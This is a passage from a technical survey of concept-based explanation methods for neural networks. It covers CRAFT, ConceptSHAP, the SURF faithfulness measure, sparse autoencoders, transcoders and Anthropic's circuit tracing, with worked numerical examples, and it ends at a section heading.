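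*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) applies NMF to random crops of photographs. Many networks are trained on crops, so a crop needs no filler around it, unlike ACE's segments. CRAFT uses all the images that the network assigns to a class, including misclassified ones. For a new image, it finds the non-negative scores that, used as weights on the concept vectors, give the sum closest to $h$.

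Late layers often merge several concepts into one. If a concept looks like a mixture, CRAFT takes the 10 per cent of crops in which that concept is strongest and factorises their activations at an earlier layer. CRAFT ranks the concepts by their Sobol indices, which measure the share of the output's variation that involves each concept, alone or in combination with others. Fel and colleagues prefer these to TCAV's derivatives, which get noisier as the layer gets further from the output.

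In one example, ResNet-50 labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the moon "shovel". The two most influential concepts looked like dirt and the ski pants people often wear to shovel snow from a driveway. This explanation is much more useful than a heatmap over the astronaut, though "ski pants" is still a name that a person gave to a set of image crops.

*A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) treats these automatic methods as forms of dictionary learning, which describes each $h$ as a combination of vectors from a fixed list. The importance scores are then attributions, like LIME's weights, but for concepts instead of pixels or patches. Sparse autoencoders also learn such a list, usually a much longer one.

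### Completeness

A list of important concepts can still omit most of what the network uses. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, measure this by asking how accurately the network could classify if it received only the concept scores. Since $\psi$ needs activations as its input, a learned function $q$ first turns the scores back into activations. Completeness is

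$$\eta(v_1, \ldots, v_K) = \frac{\sup_q \Pr[\psi(q(x')) \text{ ranks the true class first}] - a}{\Pr[f(x) \text{ ranks the true class first}] - a},$$

where $a$ is the accuracy of random guessing. Suppose a network with 50 equally common classes is right 90 per cent of the time, and right 80 per cent of the time when it receives only the concept scores. Guessing gives 2 per cent, so completeness is $0.78/0.88 = 0.89$.

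Completeness can detect concepts that matter only in combination. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 when an odd number of concepts are present, and each is present half the time. Someone who knows all but one of them can still only guess the output, so completeness is 0. Adding the last concept raises it to 1.

ConceptSHAP, the method of Yeh and colleagues, trains the vectors and $q$ together to maximise a smooth version of completeness. It also rewards vectors that lie close to patches of the training images and differ from one another. A concept's importance is its Shapley value, the average increase in completeness when the concept joins the list, over all possible orders. With two concepts in the odd-number example, the whole increase occurs when the second one joins, so each has an importance of 0.5.

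Yeh and colleagues tested the method on artificial images containing up to 15 shapes, of which only five affected the labels. Participants identified all five from ConceptSHAP's examples, compared with an average of 3.9 with PCA, 3.8 with k-means and 3.0 with ACE. On film reviews, four concepts reached a completeness of 0.97. Adding phrases typical of the most negative concept to the end of reviews lowered the average prediction from 0.52 to 0.10, while adding phrases from the most positive one raised it to 0.68. The classifier therefore responds to such phrases, though it might respond similarly to other insults and praise.

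Completeness has a weakness as a measure of fidelity, because it uses the true labels rather than the classifier's outputs. If the classifier and the concept-based version each get 10 per cent of images wrong, completeness is 1 even if they fail on entirely different images.

### Removing a concept

There is no word or patch to hide, so removing a concept means changing $h$ and running $\psi$ on the result. According to *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2025), CRAFT's own evaluation does this by setting one concept's score to zero, rebuilding the activations from the remaining scores and recording the change in the output.

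The effect of removing a concept depends on which other concepts are on the list. Suppose $h = (2, 1)$ and the output weights are $(1, 3)$, so the output is $2 \times 1 + 1 \times 3 = 5$. If the concept vectors are $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, their scores are 2 and 1, and removing the first concept leaves $(0, 1)$ and lowers the output to 3. If the second vector is $(1, 1)$ instead, both scores are 1, and removing the first concept leaves $(1, 1)$ and lowers the output to 4. The effect of removing $(1, 0)$ has halved, although the network, the input and the vector are unchanged. The document experiment had a similar problem, as adding a background region changed the scores of explanations over the same text boxes.

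ConceptSHAP instead removes a concept by dropping its score from the list, and the definition of completeness then allows a new $q$ for the remaining scores. If two concepts carry the same information, removing just one of them doesn't lower completeness, because the new $q$ can use the other's score. TCAV only measures the effect of a very small step, without removing any concept.

### Why rebuilding the activations flatters the concepts

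ICE and ConceptSHAP both measure fidelity by rebuilding $h$ and passing it to the original network. The same small network shows why this can be too generous. With $h = (2, 1)$, the arbitrary directions $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ have scores $2 + 1 = 3$ and $2 - 1 = 1$. Half the sum of the scores is 2 and half their difference is 1, which recovers $h$ exactly, so the network still outputs 5. Any two directions that are not parallel would do equally well, so the perfect result is no evidence for these particular directions.

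Real explanations use far fewer vectors than there are activations. ResNet-50 has 2,048 activations before its last layer, and five random vectors would lose nearly all of the information in those activations. With so few vectors, the fidelity score does depend on which ones are chosen, but it still measures only how much of $h$ they preserve. The original network turns $h$ into a prediction, and a person who sees the scores 3 and 1 cannot work out that the output should be 5.

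### A surrogate that uses only what the reader sees

Kumar and Ahuja return to LIME's idea that a surrogate should calculate the output from the explanation itself. They argue that the surrogate should be as simple as possible, since it represents the calculation a reader has to do. It should also use everything in the explanation, including the importances, and its errors should count for all classes. Their measure, Surrogate Faithfulness or SURF, multiplies each concept score by its importance and adds up the results:

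$$\hat{y}_i = b_i + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_{i,k}\,x'_{i,k}.$$

Here $i$ is the class, $x'_{i,k}$ is the score of its $k$-th concept, $\alpha_{i,k}$ is that concept's importance in the explanation, and $b_i$ is the network's own constant. SURF does not involve any training.

In the small example, an explanation that gives both arbitrary directions an importance of 1 produces $3 + 1 = 4$ instead of 5, so SURF detects the error. But importances of 2 and −1 produce $6 - 1 = 5$, and they also give the right output for every other $h$, because $2(1, 1) - (1, -1) = (1, 3)$. SURF therefore checks that the numbers in an explanation add up to the prediction, but it can't show that the directions mean anything to people. Kumar and Ahuja recommend pairing it with a separate test of whether they do.

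SURF reports two errors over $N$ test images and $C$ classes. The first is the average difference between the logits, and the second compares the probabilities $p$ and $\hat{p}$:

$$\text{SURF}_{\text{MAE}} = \frac{1}{NC}\sum_{x}\sum_{i=1}^{C} |y_i - \hat{y}_i|, \qquad \text{SURF}_{\text{EMD}} = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{x}\sum_{i=1}^{C} |p_i - \hat{p}_i|.$$

If the network gives three classes probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the surrogate gives 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the second error is 0.2. This error always lies between 0 and 1, but it depends mainly on the most likely classes. The logit error weights all classes equally, though its scale differs between networks.

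Both are averages over many images. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) warns that average agreement can hide how well a surrogate works for the case being explained. In one experiment, a surrogate agreed with its model better far from that case, where most of the samples lay, than near it. Similarly, a good SURF score doesn't guarantee a good explanation of a particular photograph.

### The random-concept check

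Nobody knows the true fidelity of a real explanation, so Kumar and Ahuja built three artificial ones whose order of fidelity they knew in advance. They used a ResNet-50 trained on Caltech-101, a collection of photographs of about 100 kinds of object. The "perfect" explanation has one concept per class. The concept's vector is the direction of the network's output weight vector for that class, and its importance is that weight vector's length. The second explanation keeps the concept vectors but replaces the importances with random numbers. The third randomizes both. A sound measure should give the first an error of zero and the others progressively larger errors.

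The table shows the probability error under each surrogate, averaged over ten runs. For ConceptSHAP, it uses the original version of the surrogate, which trains $q$ to match the network's class probabilities.

| Surrogate | Perfect | Random importances | All random |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICE | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.882 |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.865 | 0.865 | 0.125 |
| SURF | 0.000 | 0.862 | 0.883 |

Only SURF passes. ICE's surrogate detects random vectors, but it doesn't use the importances, so it cannot detect wrong ones. ConceptSHAP's surrogate rates the completely random explanation far above the perfect one. Its $q$ has about a million parameters, so it can probably learn which values of a random score tend to go with each class. Its failure on the perfect explanation looks like a training problem, since a suitable $q$ almost certainly exists, but users would face the same problem.

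The check also showed that agreement on the predicted label, a popular metric, is weak evidence that an explanation has the right importances. With random importances, SURF's surrogate still chose the same top class as the network 97.5 per cent of the time, although its probabilities were badly wrong.

### How existing methods score

Kumar and Ahuja then tested seven methods that find concepts automatically, with five concepts per class. Besides the methods above, they included CDISCO, which uses another form of matrix factorisation, and MCD, in which a concept is a group of directions rather than a single direction. HU-MCD is a version of MCD that takes image regions from Segment Anything. The table gives the results for ResNet-50 on Caltech-101.

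| Method | Logit error | Probability error | Same top class |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDISCO | 3.40 | 0.932 | 0.2% |
| ICE | 3.33 | 0.628 | 98.9% |
| CRAFT | 3.19 | 0.878 | 90.6% |
| ConceptSHAP | 3.28 | 0.882 | 6.3% |
| MCD | 2.60 | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| HU-MCD | 1.97 | 0.384 | 99.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 1.04 | 0.195 | 99.2% |

CRAFT and ConceptSHAP score about as badly on probabilities as the completely random explanation. The sparse autoencoder does best, but it still misplaces a fifth of the probability on average, and its lead depends on the network. With VGG11, its probability error was 0.567, not much better than ICE's 0.616.

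In the second task, a MobileNetV2 network predicted facial attributes in CelebA photographs. MCD had the lowest logit error, at 2.83, followed by the sparse autoencoder at 3.16, while the other methods had errors between 5.55 and 7.75. In the third task, a vision transformer estimated people's ages from photographs. The sparse autoencoder's surrogate differed from the network's estimate by 3.7 years on average, and CDISCO's by 32.6. ICE and CRAFT could not be used because the transformer has negative activations.

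Using more concepts did not reliably help. On Caltech-101, only MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily before levelling off, while ICE, CRAFT, CDISCO and ConceptSHAP improved little or got worse on at least one metric.

Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of these methods is faithful to the network. That is true by their definition, but the test is harder on some methods than on others. Most of the methods find a class's concepts using only images of that class, whereas SURF also applies those concepts to images of every other class. Concepts that work well for explaining images of zebras may therefore work badly on images of teapots.

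The methods also define importance differently. CRAFT's importances are shares of variation and ConceptSHAP's are shares of completeness, so multiplying them by concept scores has no obvious meaning. For MCD, Kumar and Ahuja set the importances to coefficients derived from the network's own weights, which suit SURF's formula. The poor results for CRAFT and ConceptSHAP therefore show that a reader cannot calculate the prediction from the displayed numbers, but they are weaker evidence that the concepts themselves are wrong.

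### The final layer and the case against deletion

SURF works only at the network's final layer. There, $\psi$, the rest of the network, is linear, so a weighted sum of concept scores can in principle match the output exactly. At earlier layers, $\psi$ is not linear, so even a perfect set of concepts could get a poor score. This restriction excludes ACE's usual layer, most of TCAV's results and the earlier layers where CRAFT looks for simpler concepts. Kumar and Ahuja leave an extension to future work.

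Most evaluations of concepts at earlier layers test whether deleting important concepts damages the prediction. Kumar and Ahuja reject these tests because setting a concept to zero may not remove it cleanly and may disturb other concepts. It can also produce activations unlike any that real images produce, and a complicated network may behave unpredictably on them.

The first objection holds at any layer, as the example with $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$ shows. The second matters little at the final layer, because a linear function doesn't become erratic on unusual inputs. It matters much more at earlier layers, but SURF offers no alternative there.

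Deletion can also detect an error that SURF misses. Suppose a network has one activation for fur and one for whiskers, the two are equal in every test image, and the output is three times the fur activation. An explanation that gives whiskers an importance of 3 and fur 0 matches every output, so its SURF error is zero. But setting the whiskers activation to zero leaves the output unchanged, which shows that the explanation is wrong. Unaltered test images cannot show this because the two activations never differ in them. It therefore seems better to keep deletion and use it alongside SURF, and to state exactly how the deletion test removes a concept.

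### Which parts of the image produce a concept's score

*ConceptSMILE* (Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a concept's score depends on the right part of the image. It applies LIME's procedure with the concept score in place of the class probability. The study covers three concepts in photographs of the retina: lesions, blood vessels and the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. The scores came from MedSAM, which outlines structures in medical images, and from a vision-language model given a fixed question about each photograph. Both models provide concepts as outputs, so the study did not test vectors in a hidden layer.

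For each of 40 photographs, Mollapour and colleagues blacked out random combinations of about seven superpixels, recorded the concept scores for 50 altered versions and fitted a surrogate. For MedSAM, a linear surrogate had an R-squared of 0.53. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, raised it to 0.65, and a different way of weighting the samples raised it to 0.85. But a large collection of trees is the kind of surrogate that Kumar and Ahuja object to, because no reader could work through its calculation.

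The better fit also did not ensure that the explanation highlighted the right regions. For lesions in one of the four datasets, the XGBoost surrogate had an R-squared of 0.72, but a region with a lesion received a higher weight than one without only about 22 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The surrogate had evidently learned how MedSAM's score changes when regions are hidden, but those changes did not match the lesions. Adding a hospital logo to the photographs also changed which regions mattered for MedSAM's blood vessel score. The overlap with the original explanation was between 0.25 and 0.43, where 1 means no change.

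These figures are only a first indication, because they come from 40 photographs and hidden patches were filled with black. The same procedure would work for a score such as $v \cdot h$. Hiding patches of a zebra photograph would show whether the "stripes" score comes from the animal or from a fence behind it. It would not show whether the classifier uses that score to recognise zebras, because hiding a patch also changes many other activations.

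## Replacement models built from features of a language model

A concept vector shows what one hidden layer represents, but not how earlier layers computed it or what later layers do with it. For language models, researchers have tried to trace those steps by replacing parts of the network with learned features and measuring how the features affect one another. A language model is a classifier whose labels are all the possible next tokens (words or pieces of words), and it gives each one a probability based on the preceding text. The explanation therefore still concerns a single prediction, such as why a model continued "36+59=" with "95".

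At each token position, a language model keeps a vector of activations called the residual stream, and each layer adds to it in two ways. Attention brings in information from earlier positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each position separately using thousands of neurons. A neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons.

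### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to undo this mixing. It turns the activations $h$ into a much longer list $a$, most of whose entries are zero, and then rebuilds $h$ from that list:

$$a = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\,a + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of $a$ is a learned feature, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is its concept vector. Training adjusts all the weights to minimise

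$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_k a_k.$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises activity, so $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy to give up for a shorter list. (The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ need a fixed length, or the network could shrink $a$ and enlarge the columns to compensate.)

The penalty also affects which features emerge. Suppose $h = (1, 1)$ and the available vectors are $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.71, 0.71)$. The first two together rebuild $h$ with activations of 1 each, for a total of 2. The third rebuilds it alone with an activation of 1.41. Both reconstructions are almost exact, but the penalty is lower for the single combined feature, even if the network processes the two parts separately.

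A transcoder has the same form as an autoencoder, but it learns to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input. Its features therefore approximate the MLP's computation rather than describe the model's state at one point. This makes effects between layers easier to trace, because transcoder features replace the MLP's neurons. With autoencoders, the effect of one feature on the next has to pass through those neurons, where it depends on everything else that is active.

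### From transcoder to graph

In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic built a complete method on this idea. They applied it to a small 18-layer research model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then one of the company's commercial models.

They begin by training a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read from the residual stream at one layer but can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If $h^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and $\hat{m}^{\ell}$ is the predicted MLP output, then

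$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W^{\ell}_{\text{enc}}h^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{m}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W^{\ell' \to \ell}_{\text{dec}}\,a^{\ell'}.$$

JumpReLU sets every value below a learned threshold to zero. The training loss is the sum of the squared errors at all layers plus a sparsity penalty. The largest version had 10 million features for the research model, with an average of 88 active per token, and 30 million for Haiku, with an average of 235.

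In the replacement model, the transcoder replaces every MLP. The model keeps the original attention layers and can process any text, but its errors accumulate from layer to layer. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model to explain a single prompt. They record the attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws on each earlier one, and the normalisation factors, which rescale the residual stream. They hold both fixed. They also add an error term at every layer and position, equal to the difference between the true MLP output and the transcoder's prediction. The local replacement model then reproduces the original model's output on that prompt exactly.

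Freezing those parts also makes every direct effect between features linear. The effect of feature $s$ on a later feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\,w_{s \to t},$$

where $w_{s \to t}$ adds up all the direct routes from the source's output vectors to the target's input vector, including those through the frozen attention. If $s$ has an activation of 2 and the weight is 0.3, it contributes 0.6. The contributions from earlier features, the prompt's tokens and the error terms add up to the target's input before the threshold. Drawing all these effects as arrows gives an attribution graph, which leads from the tokens to the predicted word.

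Even for a short prompt, the graph can have millions of arrows, so most of them have to go. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of each effect and scale the effects into each node to add up to 1. If $A$ is now the table of these scaled effects, the total influence along paths of every length is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I.$$

They keep the nodes responsible for about 80 per cent of the influence on the output. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of 10 and the number of arrows by a factor of 500. The calculation ignores signs, so two strong paths with opposite effects both survive. LIME's averaging can cancel opposite effects, as it did with "bad" in the film review.

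### How Haiku adds 36 and 59

The pruned graph for the prompt "calc: 36+59=" has several parallel paths. In the path that handles the last digits, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for that combination, which promotes sums ending in 5. In other paths, which handle size, features for "roughly 30" and "roughly 59" lead to a feature for sums near 92. The paths combine only at the end, in features for numbers ending in 95 and then in the output "95".

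The combination feature is there because no feature can detect "the sum is 5" in one step from the separate numbers without also responding to some wrong sums. Before the threshold, a feature's input is a sum of separate effects from the two numbers, so its values for 1+4 and 2+3 have the same total as its values for 1+3 and 2+4. If the first two values are positive, at least one of the others must be positive too.

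Ameisen and colleagues tested the graph by reversing the sign of groups of features in the original model. Reversing the "ends in 6" features suppressed the whole last-digit path and left the size path mostly intact. The model then answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9+9. By the same logic, reversing the "ends in 9" features should give a number ending in 2, but the model answered 91. The experiments give convincing evidence that the two paths are separate, but they don't convincingly explain which last digit appears.

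LIME could explain the same answer only by removing tokens. Without "36", the prompt is no longer an addition problem, so both numbers would probably get large weights, and the explanation would not show that the model treats digits and size separately. The graph, however, describes only this one sum. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen, in their part of a joint report, call such graphs "execution traces" rather than general algorithms. They also cite evidence that language models arrange numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometry. Attribution graphs of the same task break that shape into many separate lookup features. Sparse training preserves information but not geometry, so this representation also limits what the explanation can express.

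### The comparison with LIME

*Circuit Tracing* draws a comparison with a Taylor approximation, a simple formula that matches a function at one point and diverges from it elsewhere. The paper doesn't mention LIME, so the following correspondence is an analogy.

| Role | LIME | Circuit tracing |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable representation $x'$ | Words or patches, present or absent | Active features, with amounts |
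| Encoding | Fixed before any query | Learned from the model's activations |
| Decoding | Delete words or paint patches | Write altered features back into the MLP outputs |
| Surrogate $g$ | Sparse linear model | Local replacement model, shown as a pruned graph |
| Locality | Higher weight on similar inputs | One prompt, with attention and normalisation frozen |
| Fidelity | Error over many altered inputs | Size of the error terms, and intervention tests |

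The last row shows the biggest difference. LIME's surrogate can give a different output from the classifier on the input being explained, and that mismatch is informative. The local replacement model always matches the original model's output on that input because its error terms correct for the features' errors.

The film review shows that matching the original model on one prompt is little evidence for the features. LIME's equal-weight surrogate gave "not bad film" 0.6 instead of the true 0.8. Adding a constant of 0.2 corrects that score but doubles the total squared error over the four texts, from 0.16 to 0.32. Similarly, a random set of features would match the original model perfectly on its prompt once it had error terms. Evidence for the features has to come from how much the replacement model relies on its error terms and from what happens when someone changes the features.

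### How much the features account for

The most demanding test runs the full replacement model without error terms. With the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely token matched the original's on 50 per cent of a varied set of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues included only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80 per cent confidence, so agreement is probably higher on ordinary text, which has many easy tokens.

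The average normalised reconstruction error was about 11.5 per cent for the 18-layer model and 21.7 per cent for Haiku. Errors that seem modest in a single layer can compound when several layers are replaced, because each replaced layer passes its error to the next. Vision models have the same problem. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that accuracy stayed near the original model's when transcoders replaced only late layers, and fell when they replaced all layers at all positions.

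Two scores measure the error terms' share of a graph. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that starts at the prompt's tokens rather than at an error term. The completeness score gives partial credit by measuring how much of the input to each important node comes from something other than an error term. For one prompt, "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone", the scores were 0.61 and 0.80. Transcoders trained separately for each layer scored 0.37 and 0.78 on the same prompt.

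A replacement model can match the original model's output better without making the computation easier to trace. The joint report describes retraining per-layer transcoders for GPT-2 to imitate the model's final predictions. The divergence from those predictions fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705.

For some prompts, the error terms hide nearly all of the model's computation. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request, written in scrambled capitals, for malware, and Haiku refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the graph could not show what had led the model to recognise the request as harmful.

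### What the interventions show

In a broader test than the addition example, Ameisen and colleagues took the graphs for 20 prompts, switched off each feature in turn, and measured the effect on later features in the original model. These effects had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence the graphs predicted, which is good evidence that the graphs identify which features influence one another.

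However, part of that agreement is close to automatic. The researchers kept attention frozen during the interventions, so a direct arrow from one feature to another describes simple arithmetic that the experiment can hardly contradict. Longer chains are more informative. If the graph shows A activating B and B activating C, suppressing A will lower B almost by construction, so the test is whether C also changes.

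Ameisen and colleagues also made the same change in the local replacement model and the original model, then compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match. The normalised squared error was about 0.4 at that layer and grew considerably over further layers. Larger transcoders did slightly worse on this test, although they reconstructed the activations better.

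The tests in the case studies were easier to pass. The researchers changed whole groups of features, usually reversed their sign instead of setting them to zero, and reported the range of layers where the effect was strongest. Using groups is practical because single features rarely have an effect on their own. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) found that switching off one cross-layer feature usually does nothing, because other features carry the same information. On average, only about 185 features in Gemma 2 2B had any effect on their own. But a successful test of a group provides little evidence about any one feature in it.

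None of these tests covers attention, and sometimes the important step happens there. When Haiku is asked what year World War II ended, with 1945 as option B, it answers "B". The graph traces that letter to a feature for text that follows "(b)", but it doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. The researchers later found three features that seem to respond to the correct option, and interventions showed that these features play a crucial role. The graph doesn't show that role, apparently because the role depends on how the model directs its attention. Ameisen and colleagues say that in many such cases their graphs are essentially useless.

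### Are cross-layer transcoders rewarded for skipping steps?

Letting features write to many layers makes graphs shorter. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders produced a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row, which the cross-layer version merged into features at the first layer. If the layers were only amplifying the same signal, nothing is lost. But a transcoder could also merge steps that are truly different, and its sparsity penalty may encourage it to. The penalty for feature $i$ is

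$$\lambda \tanh(c\,\lVert W_{\text{dec},i} \rVert\,a_i),$$

where $W_{\text{dec},i}$ joins the feature's output vectors for all layers into one long vector. Writing with strength 1 to four layers gives that vector a length of $\sqrt{4} = 2$, while four separate features would have a total length of 4. Once a feature is active, it can write to additional layers cheaply.

A tiny network shows what can go wrong. It takes four inputs $p, q, r, s$, each 1 or −1, and should output 1 when $p$ differs from $q$ and $r$ differs from $s$. Four neurons in the first layer compute the differences:

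$$\text{ReLU}(p-q-1),\quad \text{ReLU}(q-p-1),\quad \text{ReLU}(r-s-1),\quad \text{ReLU}(s-r-1).$$

A neuron in the second layer adds them up, subtracts 1 and applies ReLU. For the input $(1, -1, 1, -1)$, the first and third neurons each output 1, so the final output is $2 - 1 = 1$.

A cross-layer transcoder can imitate this without the second step. One feature reads $p - q + r - s$ directly and has a threshold of 3. Among the sixteen possible inputs, only $(1, -1, 1, -1)$, which gives 4, exceeds the threshold. The feature writes the correct outputs for both layers. Eleven similar features cover the other inputs for which any neuron is active. With these twelve features, the transcoder is a lookup table that makes no errors and has no second-layer features.

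For the example input, the shortcut's joined output vector has three entries of 1, so its length is $\sqrt{3} \approx 1.73$. A faithful version with one feature in each of the two layers has a total length of $\sqrt{2} + 1 \approx 2.41$, so the penalty is lower for the shortcut. A cross-layer transcoder trained on a network like this learned a lookup table, with eight features in the first layer and none in the second, while per-layer transcoders recovered both steps.

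The lookup table makes wrong predictions about interventions and new inputs, so its wrong mechanism is a problem even if mechanisms matter only for such predictions. If somebody deletes the first neuron's output before the second layer runs, the real network outputs 0, but the table still predicts 1. If $s$ is −0.5 instead of −1, the network outputs 0.5, but the table predicts $3.5/4 = 0.875$. Another reply is that the difference may not matter because a single layer could compute this function anyway.

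It is less clear how often this happens in real language models. In one comparison on Gemma 2 2B, the per-layer transcoder graph showed that the word "sell" in a memorised software licence came partly from a general feature for lists of present-tense verbs. Suppressing that feature changed "sell" to "selling", even in an invented licence. The cross-layer graph had no such feature and suggested pure memorisation. But the two sets of transcoders came from different training projects, and one missing feature doesn't prove a systematic bias.

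If the penalty does favour shortcuts, early layers should have unusually many active features. In a cross-layer transcoder for GPT-2 small, the first layer had more than three times as many as most later layers, and matched per-layer transcoders showed no such pattern. However, in the joint report's cross-layer transcoders, the number generally rose through the model before dropping sharply near the end. The bias evidently depends on how the transcoder is trained. An obvious fix is to penalise the output vector for each layer separately, which would raise the shortcut's penalty to 2.41 as well. In a brief trial on a Qwen 3 model, this made little difference to how activity was spread over the layers.

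Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge the risk. In the Copenhagen example, the per-layer graph also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other over several layers. The cross-layer graph does not show this interaction, and they write that this graph is unfaithful to the extent that the interaction occurs in the model.

### What the error terms contain

Error terms sometimes carry information that the prediction depends on. The clearest tests used sparse autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B and sentences such as "The girls that the assistants hate", where the next verb has to agree with "girls". Researchers replaced the error terms at the last word with their averages in all but the final two layers. This lowered the model's preference for the correct verb form to 0.13, on a scale where 1 is the full preference.

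Restoring the 25 most important features in layer 18 or 19 raised it again to between 0.75 and 0.85. This suggests that the earlier error terms largely contain intermediate work towards features that become visible in those layers. They may instead contain complete features that the autoencoders failed to learn, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Either way, a graph that starts at such an error term leaves out part of the reason for the prediction. The experiment used autoencoders rather than cross-layer transcoders, so the proportions may differ in Anthropic's graphs.

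### The method in late 2026

By late 2026, people outside Anthropic were also using circuit tracing. The joint report had confirmed many of the original findings on small open models, and users of its public website had generated over 7,000 graphs. *CLT-Forge* (2026) added a library for training larger cross-layer transcoders. Training a transcoder still takes much more computing time than running LIME. Anthropic estimates roughly 210 hours on an H100 processor for a 2-billion-parameter model, though the same transcoder can then be used for every prompt.

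Researchers were still working on the main gaps. nuppal (2026), in *Tracing Feature Circuits*, replaced both the attention and the MLPs of GPT-2 with transcoders. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, studied why it is hard to merge graphs into a description that holds for all prompts. Features share the limited space of the residual stream, so two features that never occur together can still have a large weight between them.

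In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it was turning away from ambitious reverse-engineering. Lindsey (2026) reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had also shifted, from its long-term aim of breaking models down into interpretable components to work that would affect safety sooner, such as investigating misbehaviour.

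Some researchers also questioned whether learned features are necessary. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found that a language model's own neurons are sparse and that short descriptions can capture what they do. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of sampled cases. An MLP's output is exactly the sum of its neurons' contributions, so a graph that included every neuron would need no error terms.

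Ameisen and colleagues had tried using only the strongly active neurons in 2025, but both kinds of transcoder did substantially better. Shone and Dunlap reached a more favourable view of neurons by examining what each one adds to the output as well as what makes it fire. But they note that most interpretability tools still rely on learned features, directions in the residual stream, or separate models that describe activations in words.

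## When the representation itself contains the prediction

A surrogate can fit the classifier well just because its representation, computed from the classifier, already contains the prediction. In the extreme case, the representation is the prediction itself, $x' = f(x)$, and the surrogate returns it unchanged, $g(x') = x'$. If a spam filter gives an email a score of 0.9, the explanation for that score is then only the score itself.

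This explanation gets close to the best possible score on LIME's objective. Every altered email $z$ has the encoding $z' = f(z)$, so the error $g(z') - f(z)$ is zero for all of them, whatever the proximity weights. The surrogate has a single coefficient, so its complexity is as low as it can be without ignoring the input. The method is also model-agnostic, since it uses only the model's output.

This representation also meets most of LIME's other requirements. The entries of $x'$ should be zeros and ones, but LIME allows $f$ to return a yes-or-no label, which is a valid vector with one entry. A person can easily understand it. But it breaks the requirement by Ribeiro and colleagues that an explanation "provide qualitative understanding between the input variables and the response". The only entry is the response, so the explanation doesn't relate it to anything in the email. Decoding fails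 for the same reason, since changing the entry from 1 to 0 doesn't determine which words to delete.

Neither term of the objective can detect this. $\mathcal{L}$ only compares the surrogate's outputs with the classifier's, and $\Omega$ doesn't measure the encoding, which now contains the entire classifier. Adding a penalty for complicated encodings wouldn't solve the problem, because it would also penalize encodings built with Segment Anything. That model is larger than many of the classifiers it helps to explain, but its outlines don't depend on their predictions.

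A representation computed from a hidden layer can also contain the prediction. Kumar and Ahuja checked SURF with a "perfect" explanation whose concept scores are the class logits, up to scale and a constant. That made it a good calibration test, but telling someone that a photograph scores highly on the "zebra" concept would not explain why the network classified it as a zebra.

### Explanations that depend on the output

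Perhaps an explanation should be allowed to use the prediction. Wolf, Galanti and Hazan (2019), in *A Formal Approach to Explainability*, define an explanation as a function $E(x, f(x))$ of both the input and the output. Their example is a caption that says a picture shows broccoli because the object is green and has a flowering head and a thick stem. The caption draws on the picture and on general knowledge about broccoli. The risk is that a caption writer who knows the label could mention a thick stem that the picture doesn't show.

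Two of Wolf and colleagues' formal properties do not exclude the trivial explanation $E = f(x)$. An explanation is "valid" if some function can recover $f(x)$ from it, and "complete" if nothing in the input that is independent of the explanation can predict $f(x)$. Wolf and colleagues prove that validity implies completeness for two classes. The trivial explanation is valid because the prediction can be read off it, and complete because nothing independent of the prediction can predict it.

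A third property, consistency, does better. A hidden layer is "consistent" with an explanation if inputs with similar explanations also have similar activations in that layer. A trivial explanation can fail this test, because two very different dogs can get the same label and the same explanation while their activations differ. However, an explanation that copies the whole input would usually pass, so consistency doesn't guarantee a useful explanation. Wolf and colleagues accept that no formal definition can settle whether people will understand an explanation.

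### Ordinary words chosen by the answer

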